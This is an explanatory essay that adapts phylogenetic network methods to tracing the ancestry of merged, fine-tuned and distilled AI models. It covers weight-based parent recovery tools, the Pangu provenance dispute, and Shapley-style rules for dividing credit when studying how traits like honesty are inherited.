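
The term "phylogenetic network" also covers split networks, which show the ways in which data divide a set of species into two groups. A split network has a set of parallel lines for each division. If some prompts group models A and B against C and D, and others group A and D against B and C, the two divisions form a rectangle with a model attached at each corner. The corners don't represent ancestors. Merging, shared training data or noisy measurements could have caused the conflict, and Solís-Lemus points out that a split network can't distinguish between such causes. An analyst therefore can't derive a parentage table from one. Networks with tree nodes and hybrid nodes are called explicit networks.

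Human geneticists use admixture graphs to describe populations that divide and later mix. These graphs are mathematically the same as explicit networks, though Solís-Lemus says the two fields developed largely separately. The frequency of a gene variant in a newly mixed population is the average of its frequencies in the source populations, weighted by how much each source contributed. Merging AI models by averaging resembles this more than it resembles a gene being inherited from one parent.

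### The counterpart of a gene in a neural network

A displayed tree describes the history of something inherited whole. Pardi and Scornavacca define it for a single, indivisible character, such as one site in a DNA sequence. Whether any part of a neural network is inherited whole depends on how its developer made the network.

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) defines genes by behaviour, treating a prompt as a gene and the text that follows as its variant. It treats a model as a population because a model gives each possible continuation a probability, just as each variant has a frequency in a population. The paper acknowledges that the choice of prompts is somewhat arbitrary. "May the force be with" would be useless, for example, because every model would continue with "you". The method draws family trees without hybrid nodes, so it gives a merged model a single position. Prompts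 also aren't inherited whole, because a merged model's probability for an answer may fall between its parents' probabilities.

In layer stacking, a layer fits the definition of a gene almost exactly. *HM3* (2024) describes merging that leaves the original layers unchanged and sends each token through some layers of one model and some of another. Each layer has exactly one parent, and γ is the fraction of layers that come from a given parent. But the developer chose those layers deliberately and often took neighbouring ones together, so γ is a probability only for someone who picks a layer at random or doesn't know the merge recipe.

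In weight averaging, γ is a mixing coefficient. Suppose every weight is 2.0 in the first parent and 1.0 in the second, and their γ values are 0.3 and 0.7. If the child inherited each weight from one parent, as with genes, 30 per cent of its weights would be 2.0 and the rest 1.0. In a linear merge, they are all 1.3. Both methods produce the same average weight and the same parentage shares, but a displayed tree could not describe the history of any weight in the linear merge. Because both parents contributed to every weight, it would be wrong to say that the merged child's honesty had a 30 per cent chance of coming from the first parent.

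Some methods use more than one mixing weight. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate mixing weight for each tensor, or block of model weights. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) cuts both parents' weights at the same point and mixes the two sides in opposite proportions. If the second parent has a share of 0.9 before the cut, it has 0.1 after it. When the cut is exactly in the middle, each parent's overall share is one half whatever the proportions, so a single γ for the whole model would hide them. The analyst should record a γ for each part.

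Comparing weights by position also requires the units at each position to correspond across the parents. They usually do in fine-tunes of one base, but separately trained models need realigning first, as Gilestro's image classifiers did and as *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* (2025) also describes. Without realignment, units at the same position in two models need not correspond, just as two genes equally far from the end of a chromosome need not be the same gene.

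Distillation has no obvious equivalent of a gene, since no weights pass from teacher to student. The closest biological comparison is horizontal gene transfer, in which a population acquires genes other than by reproduction, sometimes from a distant relative. On this comparison, Z would belong to C's lineage, with a sideways arrow from A. The comparison fits in that teacher and student can have different designs, and Tang and colleagues found that even subliminal transfer does not require the same architecture. But Z has learned to imitate A with its own weights, whereas a bacterium that acquires a gene has a piece of the donor's DNA.

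*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this kind of inheritance is more like the transfer of a gene. It argues that a student model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait mainly by learning a steering vector, a single direction that shifts its internal states much as the teacher's were shifted. If so, an analyst could look for that direction in both models. However, the study found subliminal learning only when training a small set of added weights, so one direction may not explain the transfer that Tang and colleagues saw when all the weights were trained.

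A fitted network would not show which kind of transfer took place. *Inferring Phylogenetic Networks with Maximum Pseudolikelihood under Incomplete Lineage Sorting* uses the same hybrid nodes for interbreeding that founds a new population, interbreeding that brings a few genes into an existing one, and horizontal transfer. Solís-Lemus also shows that a drawing can easily mislead. Three pictures of the same network seem to show, respectively, gene flow into an existing lineage, the birth of a hybrid species, and gene flow from an extinct species.

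A small γ suggests a few acquired genes, and a value near 0.5 suggests a new hybrid species. But Solís-Lemus warns that gene flow over a long period can also give a value near 0.5. Distillation acts over many training steps, so a γ of 0.5 for A would not make Z the same kind of hybrid as Y.

### Different ancestors for different traits

A hybrid can inherit different genes from different parents, so the traits that depend on those genes can also come from different parents. Similarly, a merged model might get its honesty from one parent and its writing style from another.

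In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) built models on this principle. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics in English and others on general instructions in Swahili, Bengali, Telugu or Japanese. The language fine-tunes changed most in the first and last few layers, and the mathematics fine-tunes mostly in the second half of the network. When they restored the first five and last two layers of the mathematics fine-tunes to their original values, the models kept their improvement in mathematics, so those seven layers could come from a language fine-tune instead.

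The combined models did about 10 per cent better on average at mathematics in the four languages than either parent or an ordinary average of the parents. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) later applied the same method to both LoRA adapters and whole layers.

The recipe copies some layers whole, like genes, and blends others. In the largest version, seven of the 32 layers come from the language model, 21 come from the mathematics model, and the four where the two meet are averaged. If an averaged layer counts as half, the language model's share is 9/32, or 28 per cent, but that figure doesn't describe the ancestry of either skill. For mathematics, the restoring experiment supports giving nearly all the credit to the mathematics model.

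Suppose Y's developer had made it this way, with middle layers from A and outer layers from B, and it still scored 0.70 for honesty. The developer could replace A's layers with those of the common base, test Y's honesty, and then do the same with B's layers. If only A's layers affected honesty, A would get a share of 1 in the honesty table, whatever its share of the layers. The results with half shares for Z are as follows.

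| Source of Y's honesty | Selection | Transmission | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| A only | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| B only | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

A study of writing style might need B's row for the same model in the same year. An analyst who measures several values should therefore allow a separate parentage table for each and fill in the tables from experiments like this one. Choosing the parent whose score is closest to Y's would repeat the mistake of matching by resemblance.

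Y's honesty may be harder to divide into shares from A and B. Even in mathematics, Bandarkar and colleagues found that keeping only the largest changes preserved the improvement only if those changes covered more than 70 to 80 per cent of the parameters. If restoring A's layers and restoring B's each lowered Y's honesty, but the two losses didn't add up to the loss from restoring everything, no pair of shares would fully describe where the honesty came from.

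Biologists have the same difficulty with traits that depend on many genes. They often leave out the genes and model the trait itself as a random process running forward along the network's lines. *Adapting cluster graphs for inference of continuous trait evolution on phylogenetic networks* (2025) describes this approach. A simple rule sets a hybrid's starting value to the average of its parents' values, weighted by γ. The transmission term predicts a merge's score in the same way. Solís-Lemus mentions software that can test for transgressive evolution, in which hybrids differ from what we would expect given their parents. An example would be a merge that answers fewer questions correctly than either parent, like Gilestro's models with conflicting conventions.

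### Which networks biologists can recover

Two networks can fit the same kind of data equally well, in which case no amount of that data will show which is right. A network is identifiable if no other network fits the data equally well. Solís-Lemus reviews what mathematicians have proved about identifiability, and most of the results depend on the loops in the network, which biologists call cycles. A loop is formed by the two lines that lead into a hybrid node, followed back until they meet.

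The best results are for level-1 networks, in which *Identifiability of phylogenetic networks and quintet concordance factors* (2026) requires all the cycles to be separate from one another. From the trees of many genes, biologists can recover both the shape and the numerical values of almost any level-1 network, with some exceptions:

- They can't find the root, so they recover a network in which most lines have no direction.
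- They can never detect a cycle of two nodes.
- They can detect cycles of three or four nodes only if they have sampled suitable species, and may not be able to tell which node of a three-node cycle is the hybrid.
- They can always detect a cycle of five or more nodes.

The missing root would seriously limit a study of values. *Phylogenetic networks empower biodiversity research* explains that the direction from parent to hybrid is still known without it, but the order of ancestor and descendant among tree nodes is not. An analyst might know that Y came from A and B without knowing whether A was fine-tuned from B or B from A. If the analyst got that order wrong, a loss of honesty in training would look like a gain.

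Beyond level-1, the results need strong assumptions. One result requires each hybrid to have its own cycle with no other hybrid in it, and every ancestor to have at least one line of descent that passes through no hybrids. Both conditions rule out stacked hybrids, where one hybrid leads directly to another. Solís-Lemus describes stacked hybrids as hard or impossible to detect, and thinks the real network of life is unlikely to be level-1. Biologists restrict themselves to level-1 networks mainly because the mathematics and computation are manageable.

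Sampling several individuals of a species can help biologists distinguish some networks that look identical when every gene follows a displayed tree. This works when lineage sorting adds variation and they sample more than two copies of a gene below the hybrid. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so sampling several of them doesn't help.

### Merges that produce the difficult shapes

Common ways of merging models produce the same network shapes that biologists have trouble with. The table gives the number of nodes in the resulting cycle when the base and merged models are both available.

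| What the developer merged | Other models available | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tunes of one base | Neither fine-tune | Two nodes |
| Two fine-tunes of one base | One of them | Three nodes |
| Two fine-tunes of one base | Both | Four nodes |
| A fine-tune and its own base | None | Two nodes |
| A fine-tune and its own base | The fine-tune | Three nodes |

In the first row, a developer trains two private versions of a base model, averages them and publishes only the average. Among the public models, the average looks like an ordinary fine-tune of the base. This two-node cycle is harmless in a study of the public models, because the base gets an ancestry share of 1 either way. Three-node cycles are a bigger problem, because a merge of a public fine-tune with its own base has the same shape as a merge of that fine-tune with an unpublished sibling. The shape therefore doesn't show whether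 the rest of the merge's values came from the base or from an unknown model.

A cycle has five nodes when it includes another surviving model, for instance if a developer publishes a model after each of two rounds of fine-tuning and then merges the second model with a public sibling.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) combines several of these shapes. Its developers averaged a set of checkpoints (copies saved during training) from the last stage of training, then merged the result with a checkpoint from an earlier stage, giving the average a weight of 0.9 and the earlier checkpoint 0.1. They added the earlier checkpoint because it still handled long texts well, an ability that training the model to reason had damaged. The first average is a stacked hybrid because its only recorded use was to make another hybrid. All the parents come from a single line of training. Under the theory for species,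 there is little hope of recovering this history from only the finished model and its relatives.

Automated searches are designed to merge models that are themselves merges. Abrantes and colleagues keep an archive of models, merge two of them, and add the result if it beats the worst model in the archive. Later merges therefore use earlier ones as parents, and models that drop out of the archive leave gaps in the record. In one experiment, the archive held 20 models, all descended from two small classifiers that had learned different digits. Kim and colleagues also report second-generation merges.

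T has the same problem in the worked example. Both its parents, Y and Z, are hybrids, and their cycles overlap because A is a parent of each. The separate fine-tunes of Y and Z help because they give each hybrid a line of descent that doesn't lead into another merge. Without these fine-tunes, both hybrids would be stacked directly under T.

Different histories can produce exactly the same model. If Z had been an equal merge of A and C, T's weights would be ½A + ¼B + ¼C. A developer would get the same weights by merging B and C equally and then merging the result equally with A, or by merging all three at once in those proportions. No test of T could distinguish these histories. A, B and C have the same shares in all three, so the ambiguity doesn't affect a direct comparison of T with them, but it does affect a year-by-year analysis, which uses the scores of the intermediate models.

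Pardi and Scornavacca found a similar ambiguity about when changes occur. Evolution after a hybrid forms can be moved to the two lines leading into it without altering the displayed trees. They call this unzipping, and recommend that biologists reconstruct only the fully unzipped version of a network, since the data can't support anything more specific. For AI models, adding a task vector D to an equal merge gives ½A + ½B + D. Adding D to both parents and then merging them gives the same result. If D makes a model less honest, the merged weights therefore can't show whether the loss occurred before or after the merge.

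### Ancestors that survive as files

Biologists need these theorems largely because they no longer have the ancestors, but AI developers often do. Given the files of A, B and a linear merge of the two, they can calculate γ with simple arithmetic. If a weight is 2.0 in A, 1.0 in B and 1.3 in the merge, A's share is (1.3 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 1.0) = 0.3, and repeating the calculation on billions of other weights can confirm it. Hugging Face published the SmolLM3 recipe and promised intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can read a history that would be almost impossible to infer from the finished model.

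Dates help with the missing root, because a model can't descend from one that did not yet exist. But the date on a public file may only be its upload date, and a developer can publish a fine-tune before its parent. In biology, gene flow takes place between species alive at the same time, so when a fitted network has a time gap between parent and hybrid, Solís-Lemus reads it as possible evidence of an extinct or unsampled species. Such a gap between AI models isn't evidence of a missing model, because a developer can merge this year's model with a file from three years ago.

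The warnings from biology apply again when model files are missing. Solís-Lemus reports that popular tests for hybrids often misidentify species as hybrids, especially when extinct or unsampled "ghost" lineages contributed genes. Deleted checkpoints and companies' internal models are the equivalent of ghost lineages. An unpublished ancestor of two public models could make it look as though one had contributed to the other.

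Even a complete archive would not determine every γ. The files of A, C and Z, with their dates and the training record, would prove that Z started from C and learned from A. But Z does not contain A's weights, so the developer could not calculate γ from the weights, as is possible for a merge. The developer would have to repeat the training to learn how much of Z's honesty came from A and how much from C.

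## Recovering parents from weights and behaviour when records are missing

Z's developer kept the files and a training log, so the only open question was how to divide the credit. Most public models come with much less documentation. Hugging Face has an optional field for naming a model's base model, and nobody verifies the entries. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the site had about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and over 60 per cent of its models had no documented parent. To place those models in a parentage table, an analyst has to infer their parents from their weights or behaviour.

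### What the records contain

Bin Adil and Aamir took the 60 per cent figure from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). In that paper, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues propose the Model Atlas, a single graph of all models and the links between them. They write that over 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no documentation and fewer than 30 per cent name a parent.

The first of those claims seems to be a mistake. The underlying count comes from Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), whose *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* analysed about 800,000 models. About 36 per cent had no model card. A language model read the remaining cards and found nothing useful about ancestry in about 35 per cent of them. The two groups together make up about 60 per cent of all the models, but many models in that 60 per cent do have a card. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 per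 cent of their 1.86 million models, which fits the 2024 count. Some of the models with no documented parent may also have no parent, because their developers trained them from scratch.

Even an informative card often names only the original base model. Horwitz and colleagues checked 500 cards by hand and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent, which leaves about 165,000 models, or one in five, with a named immediate parent. An analyst who relied on the other informative cards would skip generations, which changes the split between selection and transmission.

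The gaps in the records aren't random. Laufer and colleagues found that models with recorded relatives almost always have a card, while models without them are far more likely to lack one. A parent's card is also about twice as long as its child's on average. Merges may be better documented, because the popular merging programs usually write the parents' names into the card. A study restricted to documented models could therefore contain too many merges.

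Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models listed as a source for other models had disappeared from the site. One deleted copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, left 3,038 broken references, and the researchers restored its place in the graph by hand.

Test scores are often missing too, and the atlas can be used to estimate them. In a family of 17,500 Mistral models, only 300 had a TruthfulQA score. Averaging the scores of a model's five nearest relatives predicted its own score with a mean error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored ancestry. These estimates are useful for finding a good model, but using them to study values would be circular, because an analyst who filled in missing honesty scores from a model's relatives would find that honesty hardly changed from parent to child.

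### Family trees from weights

MoTHer, the method that Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen propose, needs the models' weights but no records of who descends from whom. It has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models, and group the models that lie close together. Unrelated models are far apart even when they share a design.
2. Within each group, compare how many extreme weights two models have, to decide which is more likely to be the parent.
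3. Find the tree that connects the whole group at the lowest total distance, with a penalty for links that contradict the second step.

The second step uses kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Ten weights split evenly between 1 and −1 have a kurtosis of 1, while eight 0s, one 1 and one −1 have a kurtosis of 5. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis tends to rise while a model learns general abilities and to fall while it specialises. Among specialised relatives, the one with the highest kurtosis is therefore the likely ancestor. But the analyst has to know beforehand which kind of training each model had.

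The method placed between 83 and 100 per cent of the links correctly in four groups of 105 image classifiers that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. It did much worse on public models. When Horwitz and colleagues tried it for their atlas, it found the right parent for 33 per cent of the models in a Qwen family, 19 per cent in a Llama family and 51 per cent in a Stable Diffusion family.

They raised these figures to 79, 80 and 85 per cent with rules drawn from the documented part of Hugging Face. One rule treats the earlier upload as the parent, which was correct for 99.73 per cent of more than 400,000 recorded pairs. Another treats quantised models, which store their weights at lower precision, as having no children, because 99.41 per cent of them have none on record. The researchers also tested the rules on documented families, so accuracy may be lower where uploaders recorded nothing.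 Dates can't show which of two models came first if both predate March 2022, when Hugging Face began tracking creation dates, because it gave all older models that same date. If errors were independent, a chain of three links with 80 per cent accuracy per link would be entirely right only about half the time.

MoTHer also assumes that each model has one parent, since its last step builds a tree. Suppose A and B are fine-tunes of one base, and each has moved a distance of 1 from it in perpendicular directions. Their average is 0.71 from A, B and the base alike, so tiny differences determine which of the three looks like its parent. With three such parents, the average is 0.58 from the base and 0.82 from each parent. The merge then looks like an ordinary fine-tune of the base, and none of its three real parents is identified.

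The atlas allows a model to have several parents, but its method takes them from the model card. If the card doesn't name them, the method predicts only one parent.

In a small experiment, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen recovered the parents of merges from weights alone. They averaged each pair of three unrelated image models, fine-tuned the results, and compared them with the average weights of each original model's fine-tunes. The two most similar originals were the true parents every time. But the similarities did not measure how much each parent contributed. One equal merge had a cosine similarity of 0.976 with one parent and 0.192 with the other, presumably because the first parent's weights were about five times as large. The experiment also had only three candidate parents, all unrelated, whereas most real merges combine fine-tunes of one base model.

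### Which of two models came first

Distance alone can't show which of two related models is the parent, because it is the same in both directions. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family, called a witness.

Suppose a parent is at (0, 0) and its two fine-tunes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the fine-tunes lie in perpendicular directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the first fine-tune, the parent lies in the direction (−1, 0) and the sibling in the direction (−1, 1), so the cosine is 0.71. To decide which of two models is the parent, the analyst calculates this cosine at each and picks the model with the lower value.

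More generally, let ρ be the cosine between the changes that the two fine-tunes made, and let λ be the size of the first change divided by the size of the second. The two cosines are then:

at the parent: ρ
at the first fine-tune: (λ − ρ)/√(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

The second is larger whenever ρ is less than λ/2. The rule therefore fails when the child and the witness changed in similar ways, or when the witness changed far more than the child. In one failure, a witness from the GPT-2 family had moved 97 times as far as the child, so λ/2 was only 0.005. The two changes were almost perpendicular, but ρ was still larger than that, at 0.03.

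Such cases were uncommon among the 176 language models from 16 families that Li and colleagues tested. With one witness, the rule found the correct direction 95.3 per cent of the time, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4 per cent. Kurtosis was right 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correct answers came from Hugging Face's records, so these figures measure agreement with what uploaders wrote.

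Li and colleagues also merged pairs of siblings and checked whether the rule placed each merge below the siblings' shared base. With one witness, it did so about 96 to 97 per cent of the time. They state that this does not identify the models that were merged or, given a merge and one of its parents, show which descends from the other.

In simple cases, the rule would get that direction backwards. For example, the base might be at (0, 0), A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and Y, the merge of A and B, at (½, ½). With the base as witness, the cosine is 0.71 at A and 0 at Y, so Y appears to be A's parent. With B as witness, the cosines are 1 and −1, which leads to the same mistake. An analyst should therefore look for merges before using witnesses to set directions.

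### Reading a merge recipe from the weights

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, can estimate each parent's share of a merge without the recipe. It samples the weights, so for a seven-billion-parameter model it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. From each large weight matrix it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. The blocks' positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, and a fixed seed, so the tool reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape.

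Sampling a mixture of weights gives the same numbers as mixing the samples. If a merge is 0.7 of one parent and 0.3 of another, its sample is 0.7 of the first parent's sample and 0.3 of the second's. Write y for the merge's sample, xᵢ for the sample of candidate i, and αᵢ for that candidate's share:

y ≈ Σαᵢxᵢ, where Σαᵢ = 1

Least squares finds the shares that minimise the squared differences between the two sides. The shares are hard to recover because fine-tunes of one base are almost identical. Suppose the base has two weights, (10, 10), and its fine-tunes have (10.1, 10.0) and (10.0, 10.1). The cosine between the fine-tunes is 0.99995, and a 70:30 merge of them, (10.07, 10.03), looks much like either.

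Because the shares sum to one, we can subtract the base, x₀, from everything:

y − x₀ ≈ Σαᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

After we subtract the base, the fine-tunes become (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which are perpendicular, and the merge becomes (0.07, 0.03). The fine-tunes' shares are therefore 0.7 and 0.3, and the base's share is the remainder, which is zero here. If the three shares didn't have to sum to 1, the subtraction would leave an unknown multiple of the base in the merge, and the base is far larger than the differences we want to measure.

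Bin Adil and Aamir call this constraint "the whole trick" and report that regression without it returns noise. This may overstate its importance. If the fine-tunes' changes are perpendicular to the base and to one another, and the base is among the candidates, regression gives exactly the same shares for the fine-tunes with or without the constraint. The constraint should help more when fine-tuning also shrinks or enlarges the weights overall, since that change is parallel to the base. The constraint can't separate two parents that changed in nearly the same way, and the tool gives a warning when their task vectors have a correlation above 0.95.

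Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against merges with published recipes. For NeuralPipe, whose proportions vary from layer to layer, they fitted each layer separately. The recovered shares of one parent correlated with the published curves at 0.999 for the attention weights and 0.970 for the MLP weights.

Monarch-7B combines three fine-tunes by DARE and TIES, with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The method recovered weights of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with −0.01 for the base model. These are close to the published weights, even though two of the parents were similar enough to trigger the warning. But the tool labelled the result ambiguous and did not certify Monarch as a merge.

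This caution comes from a separate test of whether a model is a merge at all. The tool measures how much of the error left by the best single candidate is removed by fitting the best mixture. It requires 30 per cent, because a model that is only a sibling of the candidates reaches about 25 per cent. The mixture removed 78 per cent of the error for NeuralPipe but 21.9 per cent for Monarch, probably because DARE adds random noise.

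Bin Adil and Aamir attribute the sibling's 25 per cent to chance, but it may have a geometric cause. The average of two fine-tunes is closer to their base than either one is, and therefore closer to every other fine-tune of that base. If all the changes are perpendicular and of equal size, averaging two siblings reduces the squared distance to another sibling by exactly a quarter. Averaging three candidate siblings reduces it by one third, which would pass the threshold if the tool measures squared error. Including the base among the candidates removes the problem, because the base is then the best single match and no mixture of siblings improves on it.

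The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch. When the candidates were Monarch and two decoys, the fit gave Monarch a share of 1.000. When the candidates included grandparents but not Monarch, the fit spread the credit among the grandparents, with one getting 0.44. AlphaMonarch should have inherited roughly the shares in Monarch's recipe, which are all lower than 0.44. Leaving out a parent can thus give plausible but wrong numbers. A fit over grandparents would be useful if they were the last surveyed generation and all of them were on the list. For T, the equal merge of Y and Z, fitting A, B and C would correctly give the same shares as multiplying the parentage tables.

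All of this comes from a small first report by two independent researchers. Its evidence on merges is two merges and one descendant, all from the Mistral family. In a broader test, the tool identified the right base for 13 of 13 models and made no false match in 107 wrong pairings, though the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had deepened an existing model from 32 layers to 48. Someone trying to hide a model's origin could also defeat three of the tool's four kinds of comparison by reordering the model's internal units.

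### Looking for teachers in behaviour

Weight comparisons can't detect distillation, because a teacher's weights never enter the student. Even a perfect weight test on Z would identify its initialisation parent, C, but miss its teacher, A. The analyst would then attribute all of Z's ancestry to C, however much Z had learned from A. This error always favours the initialisation parent, so testing more students would not average it out. A student trained from scratch on A's answers would match no other model, and the analyst would list it in the table as a newcomer like W.

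Outputs can show what a student learned from a teacher, and analysts can compare them even when the weights are private. PhyloLM, which treats prompts as genes, builds family trees from outputs. LLM DNA, which Wu and others published in 2026, also represents models by how they function. Li and colleagues left it out of their search for each family's base model because scores of this kind are the same in both directions, so they don't show which model came first.

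A test by Nikolic and others, which uses models' outputs to detect relatedness in general, detected 146 of 160 true pairs of a base model and its descendant and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Even this low rate of false matches matters in a large search. If an analyst compares a model with its true base and 1,000 unrelated models, the test would produce on average 0.91 true matches and 0.42 false ones, so nearly a third of all matches would be false.

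These rates come from pairs in which one model started from the other's weights, so they don't measure how often such a test would find a student's teacher. Measuring that requires students whose teachers are known. The incorrect candidates should also include close relatives of the teacher, such as other fine-tunes of the same base, because these are much harder to rule out than unrelated models.

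To check whether model A taught student Z, it would help to test Z's initialisation parent, C, as well as Z, and to compare both with D, an unrelated model that had no part in the training. Suppose C gives the same answer as A on 30 per cent of prompts and Z does so on 55 per cent, while agreement with D rises from 30 per cent for C to 50 per cent for Z. Then 20 points of the 25-point rise in agreement with A probably reflect something that many models have in common, and only 5 are specific to A.

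Even those 5 points wouldn't prove that Z descends from A. Both might have learned from a third model, or from a dataset that contained its answers. A might have learned from an earlier version of Z. Models can also arrive at the same answers independently, as the one-word survey suggests. And if A was the teacher, the 5 points still wouldn't measure how much of Z's honesty came from A.

### The Pangu dispute

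Even weight evidence can leave parentage in dispute. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a case from July 2025, in which an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis linking Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer and plotted it as a curve from each model's first layer to its last. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927. HonestAGI said the correlation is usually about 0.3 to 0.7 between unrelated models and above 0.9 between a model and a version of it that another developer has trained further.

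Huawei denied that Pangu derived from Qwen. The analysis later disappeared from its public repository, and no neutral party could repeat the calculations.

If the comparison figures are right, 0.927 is fairly strong evidence, because it is well outside the range for unrelated models. But those figures came from the group that made the accusation. Unrelated models correlate at 0.3 to 0.7, so their curves must be similar for reasons other than ancestry, and two developers with similar designs and training methods might produce curves that are more alike than usual. The method also reduces all the attention weights of each type in a layer to one number.

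Comparing individual weights gives a clearer answer when two models have matrices of the same shape. In one of Bin Adil and Aamir's checks, a compressed copy of a Mistral model had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. Early checkpoints can also help a developer accused of copying, since a model trained from scratch must have passed through versions that resembled no finished model.

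For a study of values, a dispute like this can change the explanation completely. W's developer reported training it from scratch on human writing. Suppose somebody claims that W really started from C. With half shares for Z, the two accounts give these results:

| W's parent | Selection | Transmission | Newcomer term | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0 | +0.0875 | +0.0375 |
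| C | −0.1125 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.0375 |

If the developer's account is correct, average honesty rose because a new model arrived from outside. Otherwise, developers relied even more heavily on the least honest model, and somebody trained a copy of it to score 0.90, which other developers would want to know how to do. As long as the evidence is as incomplete as it was for Pangu, the analyst should publish both rows.

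## Choosing the parentage shares

Even when the parents of a model are certain, someone has to decide how much credit each one gets. For Z, that choice can reverse the sign of the selection term. An analyst could set the shares by any of five rules:

- **One main parent** gets all the credit, usually the model whose weights the descendant started from.
- **Equal shares** divide the credit evenly among the known parents.
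- **Recipe or data shares** follow the weights in a merge recipe, or each parent's fraction of the training data.
- **Similarity shares** depend on how closely the descendant resembles each parent, in its weights or its answers.
- **Causal shares** depend on how much the descendant's trait would change without each parent.

### Four tests for a rule

Shares should sum to one, because each descendant then has a single predicted score and the Price equation needs no third term. A parent's total share should also stay the same if somebody uploads it twice under different names. Suppose Y merges A and B at 0.5 each, and its recipe instead lists two identical copies of A at 0.25 each and B at 0.5. Y is the same model, but splitting credit equally among the listed parents now gives A two thirds. Choosing the entry with the largest weight as the main parent selects B. Shares based on the recipe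 weights still give A half.

The other two tests are whether a rule can give different shares for different traits and whether existing records are enough to apply it.

| Rule | Sums to one | Unaffected by copies | Can differ by trait | Works from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One main parent | Yes | Not always | No | Often |
| Equal shares | Yes | No | No | If the list of parents is complete |
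| Recipe or data shares | Yes, if the base gets the remainder | Yes | Only if teachers cover different domains | For most merges and some datasets |
| Similarity shares | After rescaling | Only if fitted jointly | If measured on answers | No, needs files or outputs |
| Causal shares | Depends on the method | Only if copies are grouped | Yes | No, needs experiments |

Recipe shares do best for merges, but they leave out Z's starting weights. Causal shares can include them, but they take much more work.

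### Leaving out one parent

The most direct way to find out what a parent contributed is to remake the descendant without it. Suppose a developer trains a student four times from the same starting weights, with different combinations of two teachers, Elm and Fir, and tests each version for honesty.

| Teachers | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Elm only | 0.5 |
| Fir only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

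Leaving out Elm lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4, so Elm's credit is 0.5. Leaving out Fir lowers it to 0.5, so Fir's credit is 0.4. These credits add up to 0.9, but the teachers raised the score by only 0.7. Alone, Elm adds 0.3 and Fir adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the student has both teachers, and leave-one-out counts it in both credits.

When teachers duplicate each other, the credits come out too small instead. If two copies of Elm teach a student and either would have been enough, leaving out one copy changes nothing, so both get zero credit.

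A parent's credit can also be negative. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) merged 70-billion-parameter fine-tunes that could call software tools. An equal merge of four scored 68.3 per cent on a test of tool calling, and leaving out functionary-medium raised the score to 78.4 per cent. By itself, functionary-medium scored 62.3 per cent, higher than one of the three remaining models, which scored 54.5 per cent, so a parent's own score was a poor guide to its effect on the merge.

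The phrase "without a parent" also needs a definition. When functionary-medium left the merge, the other three models' weights rose from a quarter to a third each, but the developers could have given its quarter to the base model instead. For a student, leaving out A could mean training on fewer examples or having another model answer the same prompts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) similarly compares the effects of deleting single training examples, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses. Replacing A's answers seems the better comparison for a study of values, because a developer who hadn't used A would probably have used another teacher.

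### Dividing a joint effect

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for what it adds. A member's final credit is the average of its credit over all possible joining orders.

If Elm joins first, it adds 0.3 and Fir then adds 0.4. If Fir joins first, it adds 0.2 and Elm then adds 0.5. Elm's average is 0.4 and Fir's is 0.3, which together make 0.7. For n parents, the Shapley value of parent i is:

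φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of the other parents, and v is the descendant's score with a given group. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

*Compositional RL* (2026) applies the Shapley value to AI models that work together and lists four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination: the credits sum to the group's total, interchangeable members get equal credit, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and a member's credit in two combined games is the sum of its credits in each.

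Even with these properties, copying a parent can change the shares. If the parents are Fir and two identical copies of Elm, and having both copies is no better than having one, each copy gets 0.183 and Fir gets 0.333. Elm's total falls from 0.4 to 0.367 because Fir is now more likely to join after a copy of Elm, and Fir adds more when it does. The analyst can avoid this by treating identical copies as one parent, but it is less clear how to treat two very similar fine-tunes.

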